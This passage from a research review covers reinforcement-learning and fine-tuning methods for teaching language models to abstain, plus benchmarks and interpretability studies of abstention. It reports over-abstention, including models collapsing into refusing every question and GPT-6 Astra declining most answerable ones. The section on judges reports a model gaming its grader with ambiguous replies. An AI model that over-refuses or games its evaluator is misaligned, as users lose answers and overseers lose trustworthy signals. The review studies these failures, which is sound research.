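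However, the comparison may exaggerate reinforcement learning's advantage. It uses the replacement version of R-Tuning, which still fine-tunes the model on reference answers to known questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers cut Llama's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems from 83.0% to 16.3%, which suggests that it taught the model to skip its working. R-Tuning probably had the same problem.

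The paper's headline result, a fall in wrong answers on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from tests in which Llama also read retrieved web pages. Right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% in those tests. When the model relied on memory, training mainly turned wrong answers into abstentions. Wrong answers on CRAG fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, and right answers fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%. On MuSiQue, the hardest test set, Llama relying on memory still gave 16.0% wrong answers and 8.2% right ones after training, so always abstaining would have scored better under the training reward.

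Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, again with retrieved pages. The figures are for Llama on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even point | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 |

They conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining is best, but they score models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which also gives abstentions no value. If an abstention is worth half as much as a right answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with zero scores 49.2. The case against a negative reward is stronger, because the model trained with zero beats the one trained with −0.5, by 25.2 to 23.1, even if each abstention loses half a point.

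Wei and colleagues also tried three ways of adding points for well-reasoned replies, but none beat the simple reward. Right minus wrong was between 35.6 and 37.0, compared with 37.2 for the simple reward. The simple reward helped larger models too, but by less. On CRAG with retrieved pages, it raised right minus wrong by about 25 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and by 11 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

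### Collapse into constant abstention

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward to train Llama 3.1 8B on NQ. When each update used 64 questions, the model soon abstained on every question. With 128 or 256 questions per update, it still answered some questions, but its accuracy dropped early in training.

To find out why, they sampled eight replies per question from untrained models and looked at groups that mixed abstentions with other replies. Most of these groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, like the first row of the table of advantages above. In such a group, training makes abstention more likely whenever the reward for abstaining exceeds the reward for a wrong answer. Early in training, the model probably can't yet separate these questions from those it could answer, so it abstains more on both. Once all eight replies to every question are abstentions,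 all the advantages are zero and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

The first part of their remedy is a reward that depends on the whole group of eight replies. If at least one reply is correct, the method treats the question as one the model can answer, so correct answers get +1 and both wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is correct, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1.

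This reward can't prevent the trap by itself. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, the reward for abstaining rises from 0 to +1, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the increase. The advantages are still 1.73 for abstaining and −0.58 for a wrong answer. The new reward changes the advantages only in groups with a correct answer. With one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the advantage of abstaining falls from 0.71 to −0.38.

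This reward lowers the chance of being right at which answering becomes better than abstaining. Suppose the other seven replies all attempt an answer, each with the same chance p of being right. Abstaining earns +1 if all seven fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁷, and −1 otherwise. Answering has the higher expected reward when p exceeds (1 − p)⁷, which means p above about 20%, compared with 50% under the simpler reward. If the model abstains in about half of its replies, the threshold is closer to 30%.

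The second part of the remedy splits training into two stages. In the first, half the questions use a right-or-wrong reward, which gives no credit for abstaining, and the other half use the group-dependent reward. In the second, every question uses the group-dependent reward. The table shows results for Llama on NQ, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
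|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 |
| Group-dependent reward throughout | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 | 22.0 |
| First stage throughout | 50.6 | 31.4 | 18.0 | 19.2 |
| KARL (both stages) | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 |

The group-dependent reward alone did no better than rewards of +1, 0 and −1, so the improvement depends on the first stage. The full method gave 7.8 more right answers per 100 questions than those rewards did, but also 5.2 more wrong ones. This is a net gain if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

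With Qwen 2.5 7B, the trade was worse. KARL gave 14.4 more right answers per 100 NQ questions than +1, 0 and −1, but 19.1 more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues nevertheless report a large improvement in their main measure, from 26.0 to 51.3. With T, U and F as the shares of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, the measure is

reliability = (1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T

This formula is seriously flawed because replacing an abstention with a wrong answer raises the score of any model that abstains on more than half of the questions. The Qwen model trained with +1, 0 and −1 abstained on 83 of every 100 questions. If it had answered 33 of those 83 wrongly instead, its score would have risen from 26 to about 37. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) also criticises this measure for encouraging hallucination. At least for Qwen, KARL's evidence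 that it avoids the trap is therefore more convincing than its claim to a better overall balance.

The results also depend on how hard the training questions are for the model and how many replies are in each group. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama only on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Training only on questions it got right about 10% of the time worked almost as well as training on the ordinary mixture. Cutting the group from eight replies to four increased abstentions to 56.8% and lowered right answers to 32.2%, as one would expect, because four attempts are less likely to include a correct one. Sixteen replies did no better than eight.

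### Changing the price of abstaining

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of rewards on two small models. It used four-option medical entrance exam questions from MedMCQA and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong answers earned −1. Each cell in the table below gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

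| Reward for abstaining | Break-even point | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The results fit the formula well. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so when the reward for abstaining is −0.5, abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing, and neither model abstained. Granite answered 46.8% of questions correctly before training. A model with that accuracy that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would maximize its expected reward by always answering at −0.25 and always abstaining at 0 or above, and Granite nearly did this. Qwen started at 67.5%, just above the highest break-even point, and kept answering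 most questions.

Jha and colleagues recommend moderate rewards, from about −0.25 to 0.3, but Granite's abstention rate rose from 7% to 100% within that range. A reward that suits one model can therefore make another abstain on every question. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points in the table could easily be due to chance.

The opposite happened with open-ended maths problems. Granite abstained on only 0.03% of them before reinforcement learning and never abstained afterwards. GRPO can only reinforce replies that the model writes, so a reward for abstaining has no effect on a model that never abstains.

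Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first fine-tuning the model on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. They report that, compared with the untrained model, this halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning, and with a slightly higher reward for abstaining, had produced 66% right answers and 34% wrong ones. Compared with that model, the fine-tuned one gave 31 fewer right answers and eight fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

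Labels based on Granite's own mistakes did worse still on the maths problems, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the proportion of "I don't know" replies, which made up about 60% of the model's output after fine-tuning. As in Cheng and colleagues' experiment with borrowed labels, it is hard to separate the effect of placing the labels better from the effect of having more of them.

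### Adjusting the advantage

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rewards of +1, 0 and −1 but changes the advantage of abstaining. It adds λ(1 − 2p̂) to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of a group's attempted answers that are correct and λ is usually 1. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, p̂ is 0 and the advantage of abstaining rises from 1.73 to 2.73. With five correct answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions, p̂ is 5/6 and the advantage falls from −0.71 to −1.37.

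They add the adjustment after computing the advantages because changing the reward would also change the group's mean. On hard questions, that would reduce the advantage of the rare correct answers. When they changed the reward instead, average accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%, while the F-score for abstention rose only slightly, from 72.45 to 72.60.

Even with a fixed reward for abstaining, the comparison within each group accounts for a question's difficulty, because abstaining gains only when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Pan, Zhao and colleagues argue that a fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult. TIAR's adjustment is positive when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and negative when correct answers outnumber wrong ones, so it strengthens the existing signal without changing the point at which abstaining breaks even.

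The measured gains are too small to show that the adjustment helps. On AbstentionBench, TIAR had a higher F-score than the unadjusted reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and it would win on at least that many by chance 36% of the time. Each method had only one training run. The paper claims the best F-scores in five of six categories, but its table, which has one dataset per category, shows TIAR first in two categories with Llama and three with Qwen, including one tie for each model. The total is five only if a category counts when TIAR leads or ties with either model. The adjustment is also sensitive to λ, since both accuracy and the F-score dropped sharply at 0.3.

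These experiments show that the abstention trap isn't inevitable. The unadjusted baseline didn't collapse, although it used groups of eight replies and 64 questions per update, the same settings with which Gao and colleagues saw total collapse. However, it trained on different questions and for only 20 updates.

A developer might instead let users choose how cautious the model is. Pan, Zhao and colleagues describe a method by Jiayun Wu and colleagues in which the user sets a risk level t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, so answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the model's chance of being right is t.

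### Rewarding agreement between answers

An and Xu have the model write ten answers to every question and mark each one "sure" or "unsure". A small language model then groups the answers by meaning, as in the method for measuring semantic entropy. The model being trained earns a point for each answer it marked "sure" that falls in a group of five or more, and for each answer it marked "unsure" that falls in a smaller group.

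Suppose six of ten answers name Linz as a chemist's birthplace and the other four name four different towns. A measure of disagreement would give the question a single score, whereas under this reward the right mark is "sure" for Linz and "unsure" for each of the other towns. If the developer wants abstentions, a program has to hide the unsure answers, as with the padded version of R-Tuning.

Measuring agreement among the model's answers requires no reference answer, but An and Xu also had to reward correct answers. Without that reward, the model marked nearly everything "unsure", because it could earn full points by giving wrong answers that differed from each other and expressing doubt about them. The extra reward doesn't fix consistent mistakes, because ten identical wrong answers still earn a point each if marked "sure".

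They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on ParaRel and used the same 0-to-100 reliability score as the GeoDe tests. The "GRPO with entropy" version of their method rewards the model according to the disagreement among all the answers.

| Model | Method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | NQ | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | GRPO with entropy | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
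| Llama 3 8B | An and Xu's reward | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | R-Tuning | 82.7 | 54.4 | 38.7 | 48.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GRPO with entropy | 79.0 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | An and Xu's reward | 76.6 | 81.1 | 66.8 | 64.6 |

R-Tuning did best on the kind of question used in training, while the new reward did best on the other three sets. The new reward's lead over GRPO with entropy on those sets suggests that judging each answer separately generalizes better than judging the question as a whole.

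### Naming the missing information

An abstention is more useful if it explains what the model would need to answer. In one example from *Abstain-R1*, the model must find x² + y, where x is positive and cos(arctan x) = x, but the problem never defines y. "I don't know" is a correct reply, but adding "because the problem doesn't define y" lets the user see how to fix the problem.

The paper's reward has separate rules for answerable and unanswerable questions.

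| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

A reply in the required format earns one more point in every case. A small language model checks the explanation against a reference explanation.

The larger reward for a correct explanation also affects when the model should abstain. Suppose a model would certainly solve a problem if the problem were answerable, but some necessary information may be missing. If the model can name the missing information, abstaining has the higher expected reward when the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds 67%. If it can't, that threshold rises to 87%.

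On an answerable question, this reward gives a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. Guessing therefore always scores higher than abstaining, however hard the question is, so the reward doesn't train a model to recognise gaps in its parametric knowledge.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned from about 4,600 examples of reasoning and clarification written by DeepSeek-V3. It then trained with GRPO on SUM, the altered maths problems described earlier, with about 30% unanswerable questions. The paper reports that the model became competitive with much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, at handling unanswerable questions. However, most of the paper's main test comes from the same groups of tasks as the 4,600 examples, and the same procedure generated both. This gives the trained model an advantage over systems that weren't trained on similar examples.

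### Rewards that follow the model's knowledge

Suppose that early in training, a model answers a question about a chemist's birthplace eight times, naming a wrong town six times and abstaining twice. The reward then favors abstaining. If the model later names the right town in five of eight replies, the reward discourages abstaining on the same question. A label made before training would still teach the model to abstain, a problem that CRaFT's rehearsal step tries to reduce.

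Wei and colleagues tested whether such fixed labels add anything to the reward. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as unknown if none was correct. For unknown questions, abstaining earned +1 and any other reply got −1. With retrieved pages, the average score, right minus wrong answers, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute this to the labels going out of date. The rule also penalised the model for finding the correct answer to a question marked as unknown.

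Scoring fresh replies also did better in their comparison with DPO. DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs scored −10.1 on the same measure. Making new pairs from the updated model raised the score to 12.6 by the third round, but the score fell to −2.0 in the fourth. GRPO, which uses fresh replies throughout, scored 25.6.

However, a group's replies show what the model knows only if some of them are attempts to answer. If all eight are abstentions, they look the same whether or not the model could have answered. Gao and colleagues encountered the reverse problem when they used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage. The model stopped abstaining, and because it wrote no abstentions in the second stage, the new reward couldn't make it start again.

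### Reference answers and judges

All these methods still use reference answers, so a developer moving to a new subject has to write or generate new ones. *Abstain-R1* also requires labels showing which questions are unanswerable and what is missing from each.

Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 questions with eight replies each, so a judge had to score about 154,000 replies in one pass through the data. Pan, Zhao and colleagues used about 107 GPU-hours for 20 updates.

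A judge that rejects correct answers because of their wording makes a model too cautious. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a simple rule, the trained model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest. The break-even formula explains why. If the judge accepts only half of the correct answers, a model that is certain of an answer has only a 50% chance of earning the point, so with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, answering earns no more on average than abstaining.

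A more flexible judge can be exploited in a different way. Gao and colleagues used a language model to sort replies into correct, wrong and abstaining, and found that the model in training learned to write ambiguous replies. The judge counted such a reply as correct if it contained the right answer and as an abstention if it didn't, so the model avoided the penalty for being wrong. They now use a program to search for phrases such as "I don't know" first, and send only the remaining replies to the judge.

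## How far trained abstention transfers, and whether it lasts

Developers usually train abstention on one or two kinds of question, but users ask many more. Results so far are mixed on how well the training carries over to other kinds. For most of Song and colleagues' models, training on impossible maths problems carried over to SelfAware's unanswerable questions, but knowledge-weighted training on failures to recall facts mostly did not. R-Tuning also did much worse on kinds of question not used in training.

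### Six reasons to abstain

*AbstentionBench* is a much broader test. Researchers at Meta reviewed 82 datasets, kept 17, and made three more by deleting the background information from maths and science problems. The 20 sets cover six scenarios and contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline, along with answerable ones to detect over-abstention.

| Scenario | Why the model should abstain |
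|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail wouldn't help |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's pretraining |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience |
| Underspecified context | The problem or passage lacks a necessary detail |
| Underspecified intent | The question leaves unclear what the user wants |

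None of these questions is about an established fact that a particular model never learned, such as the obscure chemist's birthplace, though the stale questions come closest. The test therefore shows how well models abstain for other reasons, but it provides little evidence of how well a model recognises gaps in its own memory.

The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. It counted replies with caveats or partial answers as abstentions.

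Abstention recall varied between datasets, from nearly perfect on Known Unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. No model did best on every dataset. o1 beat GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises but not overall. Model size made almost no difference. On average, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version. More accurate models abstained more often on maths problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained.

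The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a series of open models built on Llama 3.1, with a version released after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved abstention in most scenarios, but supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced it when the context lacked a necessary detail. The researchers suggest that the training data contained few such questions. The final stage, reinforcement learning on maths and instruction-following tasks with automatically checked answers, lowered abstention.

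### The effect of reasoning training

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, *AbstentionBench* compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they came from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Reasoning training cut abstention recall by 24% on average. Recall also fell on maths and science questions, which such training emphasises. s1.1 answered more solvable maths and science problems correctly but often invented the information missing from unsolvable ones.

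Letting s1.1 reason for longer didn't improve its abstention. As the limit on its reasoning rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same pattern, but the results for o1 were mixed.

The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. A system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models without much loss of precision. This suggests that reasoning training made the models somewhat less willing to abstain, not only less able to notice a problem. The researchers, however, doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness.

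Two pairs of models are limited evidence for a claim about reasoning training in general. But Song and colleagues found a similar loss with ordinary maths problems, and adding some unsolvable problems reversed it in most of their models. The loss may therefore come from training only on problems that have answers.

Newer models still make both kinds of error. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three question sets that AbstentionBench also draws on. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. They also leaned towards abstaining on about a third of the answerable ones.

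### Why models answer anyway

Nguyen and colleagues looked inside these models to find out why. Before writing its first word, a model gives every possible first token a score. They define a margin from these scores:

Δ = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had useful information about which questions to decline but didn't always use it.

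The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers. To find which of these components matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued this training twice, once with pressure to close every gate and once with pressure to open every gate. They call the components whose gates stayed open despite the first pressure "commitment-promoting", and those whose gates stayed closed despite the second "abstention-promoting". Together these made up about 5% of a typical model's components. The commitment-promoting ones tended to be in earlier layers.

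They tested the two groups by removing or amplifying them.

| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove abstention-promoting components | 17.1% of decisions switched to answering and 7.8% to abstaining; AUROC fell by 0.03 |
| Remove commitment-promoting components | 31.7% switched to answering and 3.4% to abstaining; AUROC fell by 0.17 |
| Amplify abstention-promoting components up to 3 times | Answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%; over-abstention rose from 32.0% to 41.5% |
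| Amplify commitment-promoting components up to 3 times | Over-abstention fell from 32.0% to 21.0%; answers to unanswerable questions rose from 29.6% to 41.8% |

The second row is surprising because removing components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more. The name is misleading, since the gate training selects components that push harder towards answering on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Such a component may push towards abstaining on unanswerable questions, and removing it takes that push away. These components therefore seem to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, which also explains the large drop in AUROC. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components lowered AUROC by only 0.07.

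Amplification mostly reduced one error while increasing the other, much as a more cautious prompt would. But the two groups differed at extreme strengths. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components tenfold nearly eliminated over-abstention, while even a thousandfold increase in the abstention-promoting ones left many unanswerable questions answered. At such strengths the amplified signal overwhelms everything else reaching the next layer, so the test shows what each group can do alone. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signals for abstaining arrive late and are often too weak to reverse an earlier tendency to answer.

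They then trained a small network to predict from the components' contributions whether the model should answer. This raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cut over-abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network that used randomly chosen components barely outperformed the model's own margin, so the selected components carry unusually useful information.

Some of this gain transferred to two other datasets. Without retraining, the network raised the share of correct decisions from about 67% to 76% on SelfAware and from about 87% to 92% on HotpotQA. However, both resemble datasets used to train the network, one of which consists of questions with no definite answer and another of questions that require combining several facts. The study also excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, so it can't show whether the same components are at work when a model makes up such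 an answer, for example a chemist's birthplace.

### One direction or several

If all abstention depended on one internal signal, training a model to decline for one reason should help it decline for others. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* tests this for ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety, using pairs of prompts that share a template and differ in one detail.

| Reason to decline | The model should decline | The model should answer |
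|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When the film *Casino Royale* came out | When the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie* | Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* |
| Safety | How to pick the lock on a front door | How to draft a weekly meal plan |

For each reason, they averaged the model's activations over 64 prompts of each kind and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction r. To steer the model, they changed its activations x at one layer:

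x′ = x + m × r

A positive m should make the model abstain more, and a negative m should make it abstain less. In the main model, Qwen3-4B, the strongest usable setting was m = ±16. In some middle layers, adding a direction increased abstention on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented things, but it also caused over-abstention for all three reasons. Subtracting a direction made the model abstain less often on questions where it should have abstained, also for all three reasons. Random directions had no clear effect.

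Each direction also affected behaviours other than its own. The ambiguity direction changed how often the model abstained on questions about invented things, but did not affect safety refusals. The missing-knowledge and safety directions each affected both of the other behaviours. Weakening safety refusals can also cause hallucinations. In one case, the model was unsure who played "Susie Trenton", an invented character, in a real film, but after the researchers subtracted the safety direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist.

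The directions overlap only slightly. Their cosine similarity was 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. The overlap is probably real, because random directions typically have similarities within about 0.02 of zero. But even at 0.19, less than 4% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Son and colleagues found a much higher similarity between missing knowledge and safety (at least 0.70), but they used different models and prompts, and their figures came from the layer where the directions agreed most. The lower figures compare directions taken from different layers, which could reduce the similarity.

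A small overlap between the directions would explain partial transfer. Training that moves a model along one direction would also move it slightly along the others, by an amount that depends on which reason for abstaining was trained. However, the researchers tested only two small models, and steered them instead of training them. Their missing-knowledge questions were also all about invented things, so the missing-knowledge direction may not apply to an unknown detail of a famous person's life.

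### Fine-tuning on new facts

Later training can undo a model's ability to abstain well, for instance when a company fine-tunes a chat model on its own records without considering abstention. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this on versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that already abstained well. They taught the models new facts from one of three sets. Two of the sets, PISTOL and TOFU, consist of invented facts, and the third covers news from the first half of 2025, after both models' training data ended. They then asked questions that the models had no way to answer.

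Kevin Farrell announced the death of Pope Francis on April 21, 2025. Asked about the announcement before fine-tuning, Llama replied that it wasn't aware of any death announced by Farrell that day. After ordinary fine-tuning on PISTOL, an unrelated dataset, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy." After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, it named Ringo Starr.

The table gives the percentage of replies to unverifiable questions that human judges accepted as admissions of ignorance.

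| Model | Method | PISTOL | TOFU | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | LoRA | 0.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | R-Tuning | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Experience replay | 80.6 | 48.7 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | SEAT | 95.4 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | LoRA | 4.7 | 15.2 | 5.8 |
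| Qwen 2.5 7B | R-Tuning | 5.2 | 18.9 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Experience replay | 63.9 | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SEAT | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning eliminated abstention in all six cases. This fits Kang and colleagues' account of guessing, since every example in the new data paired an unfamiliar question with a definite answer. Experience replay, which mixes other unseen data into the training, preserved about half to four fifths of the abstentions. R-Tuning's scores may be unfair, because its padded version always answers before stating its doubt.

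SEAT has two parts. First, it freezes a random 80% of the model's weights, which limits how far fine-tuning can move the model. Second, it makes a copy of each training example with the subject's name replaced by an invented one, and penalises the model if its predictions on the copy differ from those of the original model. If the new data gives the birthplace of one employee, the model should learn that fact and still admit ignorance about a made-up colleague. The combined loss is

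L = L_facts + γ × KL(original model ‖ fine-tuned model)

Here L_facts is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, KL measures the difference between the two models' predictions on the altered examples, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer doesn't need abstention labels or a test of what the model knows.

The name penalty and the weight freezing both helped. For Llama trained on PISTOL, abstention was 63.0% with the name penalty alone, 80.6% with freezing alone and 95.4% with both. Choosing which weights to freeze by their importance to abstention raised the freezing-only result to 90.5%, but gave no improvement when combined with the name penalty. The models still learned the new facts almost perfectly.

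Shen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning destroys abstention by shifting the model's activations. They derive a limit on how much an abstention score can change:

change in average abstention score ≤ constant × average shift in final activations on unknown questions

So a large loss of abstention requires a large shift in activations, though activations could also shift a long way without affecting abstention. Better evidence comes from experiments in which freezing more weights generally reduced the shift on unseen questions and preserved more abstentions, with the best result when 80% were frozen.

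SEAT also worked on invented data the models hadn't been trained on. Models trained on PISTOL abstained on 91 to 94% of TOFU questions, and models trained on TOFU abstained on 92 to 96% of PISTOL questions. They still recalled 99% of ordinary facts, so they hadn't become cautious about everything. But these tests contrast common facts with invented or unverifiable ones, and the name penalty directly trains the model to keep its original behaviour on invented names. Shen and colleagues didn't test real but obscure facts, which are harder because a model has to judge the limits of its own memory.

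Kaplan and colleagues used a similar penalty to keep a model from forgetting old facts as it learned new ones. The two results suggest that developers can add knowledge without making the model forget old facts or stop abstaining, provided they keep it close to its earlier behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning of a finished model by a customer doesn't include such a penalty, so it protects neither the old facts nor the abstention.

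### Irrelevant documents

Retrieved documents can disrupt a model's abstention without any further training. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (AAAI 2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested Llama models in English and Qwen models in Chinese. They sampled 16 answers to each question to find out what a model knew, then gave it different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant passages.

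When all ten passages were irrelevant, the models abstained much more often on questions they reliably answered without any documents. For example, a model may correctly give the date the 2022 Winter Olympics ended when it has no documents, but answer "I don't know" after a passage about a new bobsleigh event at the same Games. It seems to abstain because the documents don't contain the answer, even though it can answer without them.

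Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. They measured confidence as the share of sampled answers that agree with the most common answer. They then computed the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong). A lower score is better.

| Passages | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
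| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| 10 irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| 1 relevant, 9 irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |

A single relevant passage greatly improved the match in both languages. Irrelevant passages clearly lowered it only in English. These scores exclude questions on which the models abstained.

R-Tuning made over-abstention worse when the models had documents, while in-context fine-tuning reduced it. In-context fine-tuning puts both relevant and irrelevant passages in the training prompts and trains the model to abstain only if neither its own knowledge nor the passages can supply the answer. Sun and colleagues used the same rule in *Divide-Then-Align*. Abstention training for a system that searches should therefore include both relevant and irrelevant search results.

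Better abstention didn't always bring better calibration or more correct answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a step after training that chooses between answering with the documents, answering without them and abstaining. The choice depends on the model's uncertainty and how it changes when the documents are added. This step improved the overall quality of the answers. In the Olympics example, it means the system can ignore the useless passage and answer from the model's own knowledge.

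### Caution in current models

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured abstention in leading commercial models with *FinCutBench*, a set of four-option questions about Chinese and American financial facts, such as interest-rate decisions and share-price movements, sorted by the month each fact became public. They used 1,800 questions from January to September 2026 and asked each one three times under two prompts. One prompt required an answer, and the other also allowed "IDK", but only if the available information was insufficient to choose.

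The models include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and three versions of its predecessor, GPT-5.6. The figures are percentages, and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Right when forced to answer | Right, abstention allowed | Wrong, abstention allowed | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 96.4 | 98.4 |
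| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7 | 9.5 | 3.1 | 87.4 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0 | 18.9 | 17.4 | 63.7 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 82.9 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 84.6 | 69.9 |

Astra was almost never wrong when it answered, but it answered fewer than one question in 25. When it had to answer every question, it scored 53.8%. If it could answer some questions without guessing and had a 25% chance of guessing the rest correctly, that score means it could answer about 38% without guessing. When it could abstain, it answered only 3.5% of all the questions correctly, so it abstained on roughly nine in ten of those it could have answered without guessing. This estimate is crude, because a model can also rule out some options without being able to identify the answer, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

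Astra could evidently pick out some questions on which it was very reliable, because only about 54% of its few answers would have been right if it had chosen questions at random. But its threshold for answering was extremely high. Its score, measured as correct minus wrong answers, was about 3 per 100 questions when it could abstain and would have been about 8 if it had answered everything. Sol had less knowledge but scored about 6 when it could abstain. If a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good, Astra's level of abstention beats answering everything, though a lower threshold might do better than either.

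Some abstention is reasonable here, because the nine months include questions from both before and after Astra's knowledge ran out. OpenAI gives its knowledge cutoff as April 30, 2026, and Li and colleagues found that its accuracy reached its low level in June. A model that recognised this boundary well would answer many questions from the early months and few from the late ones. Astra abstained on 96.4% of the whole set, so it also declined most of the questions from the early months that it could have answered.

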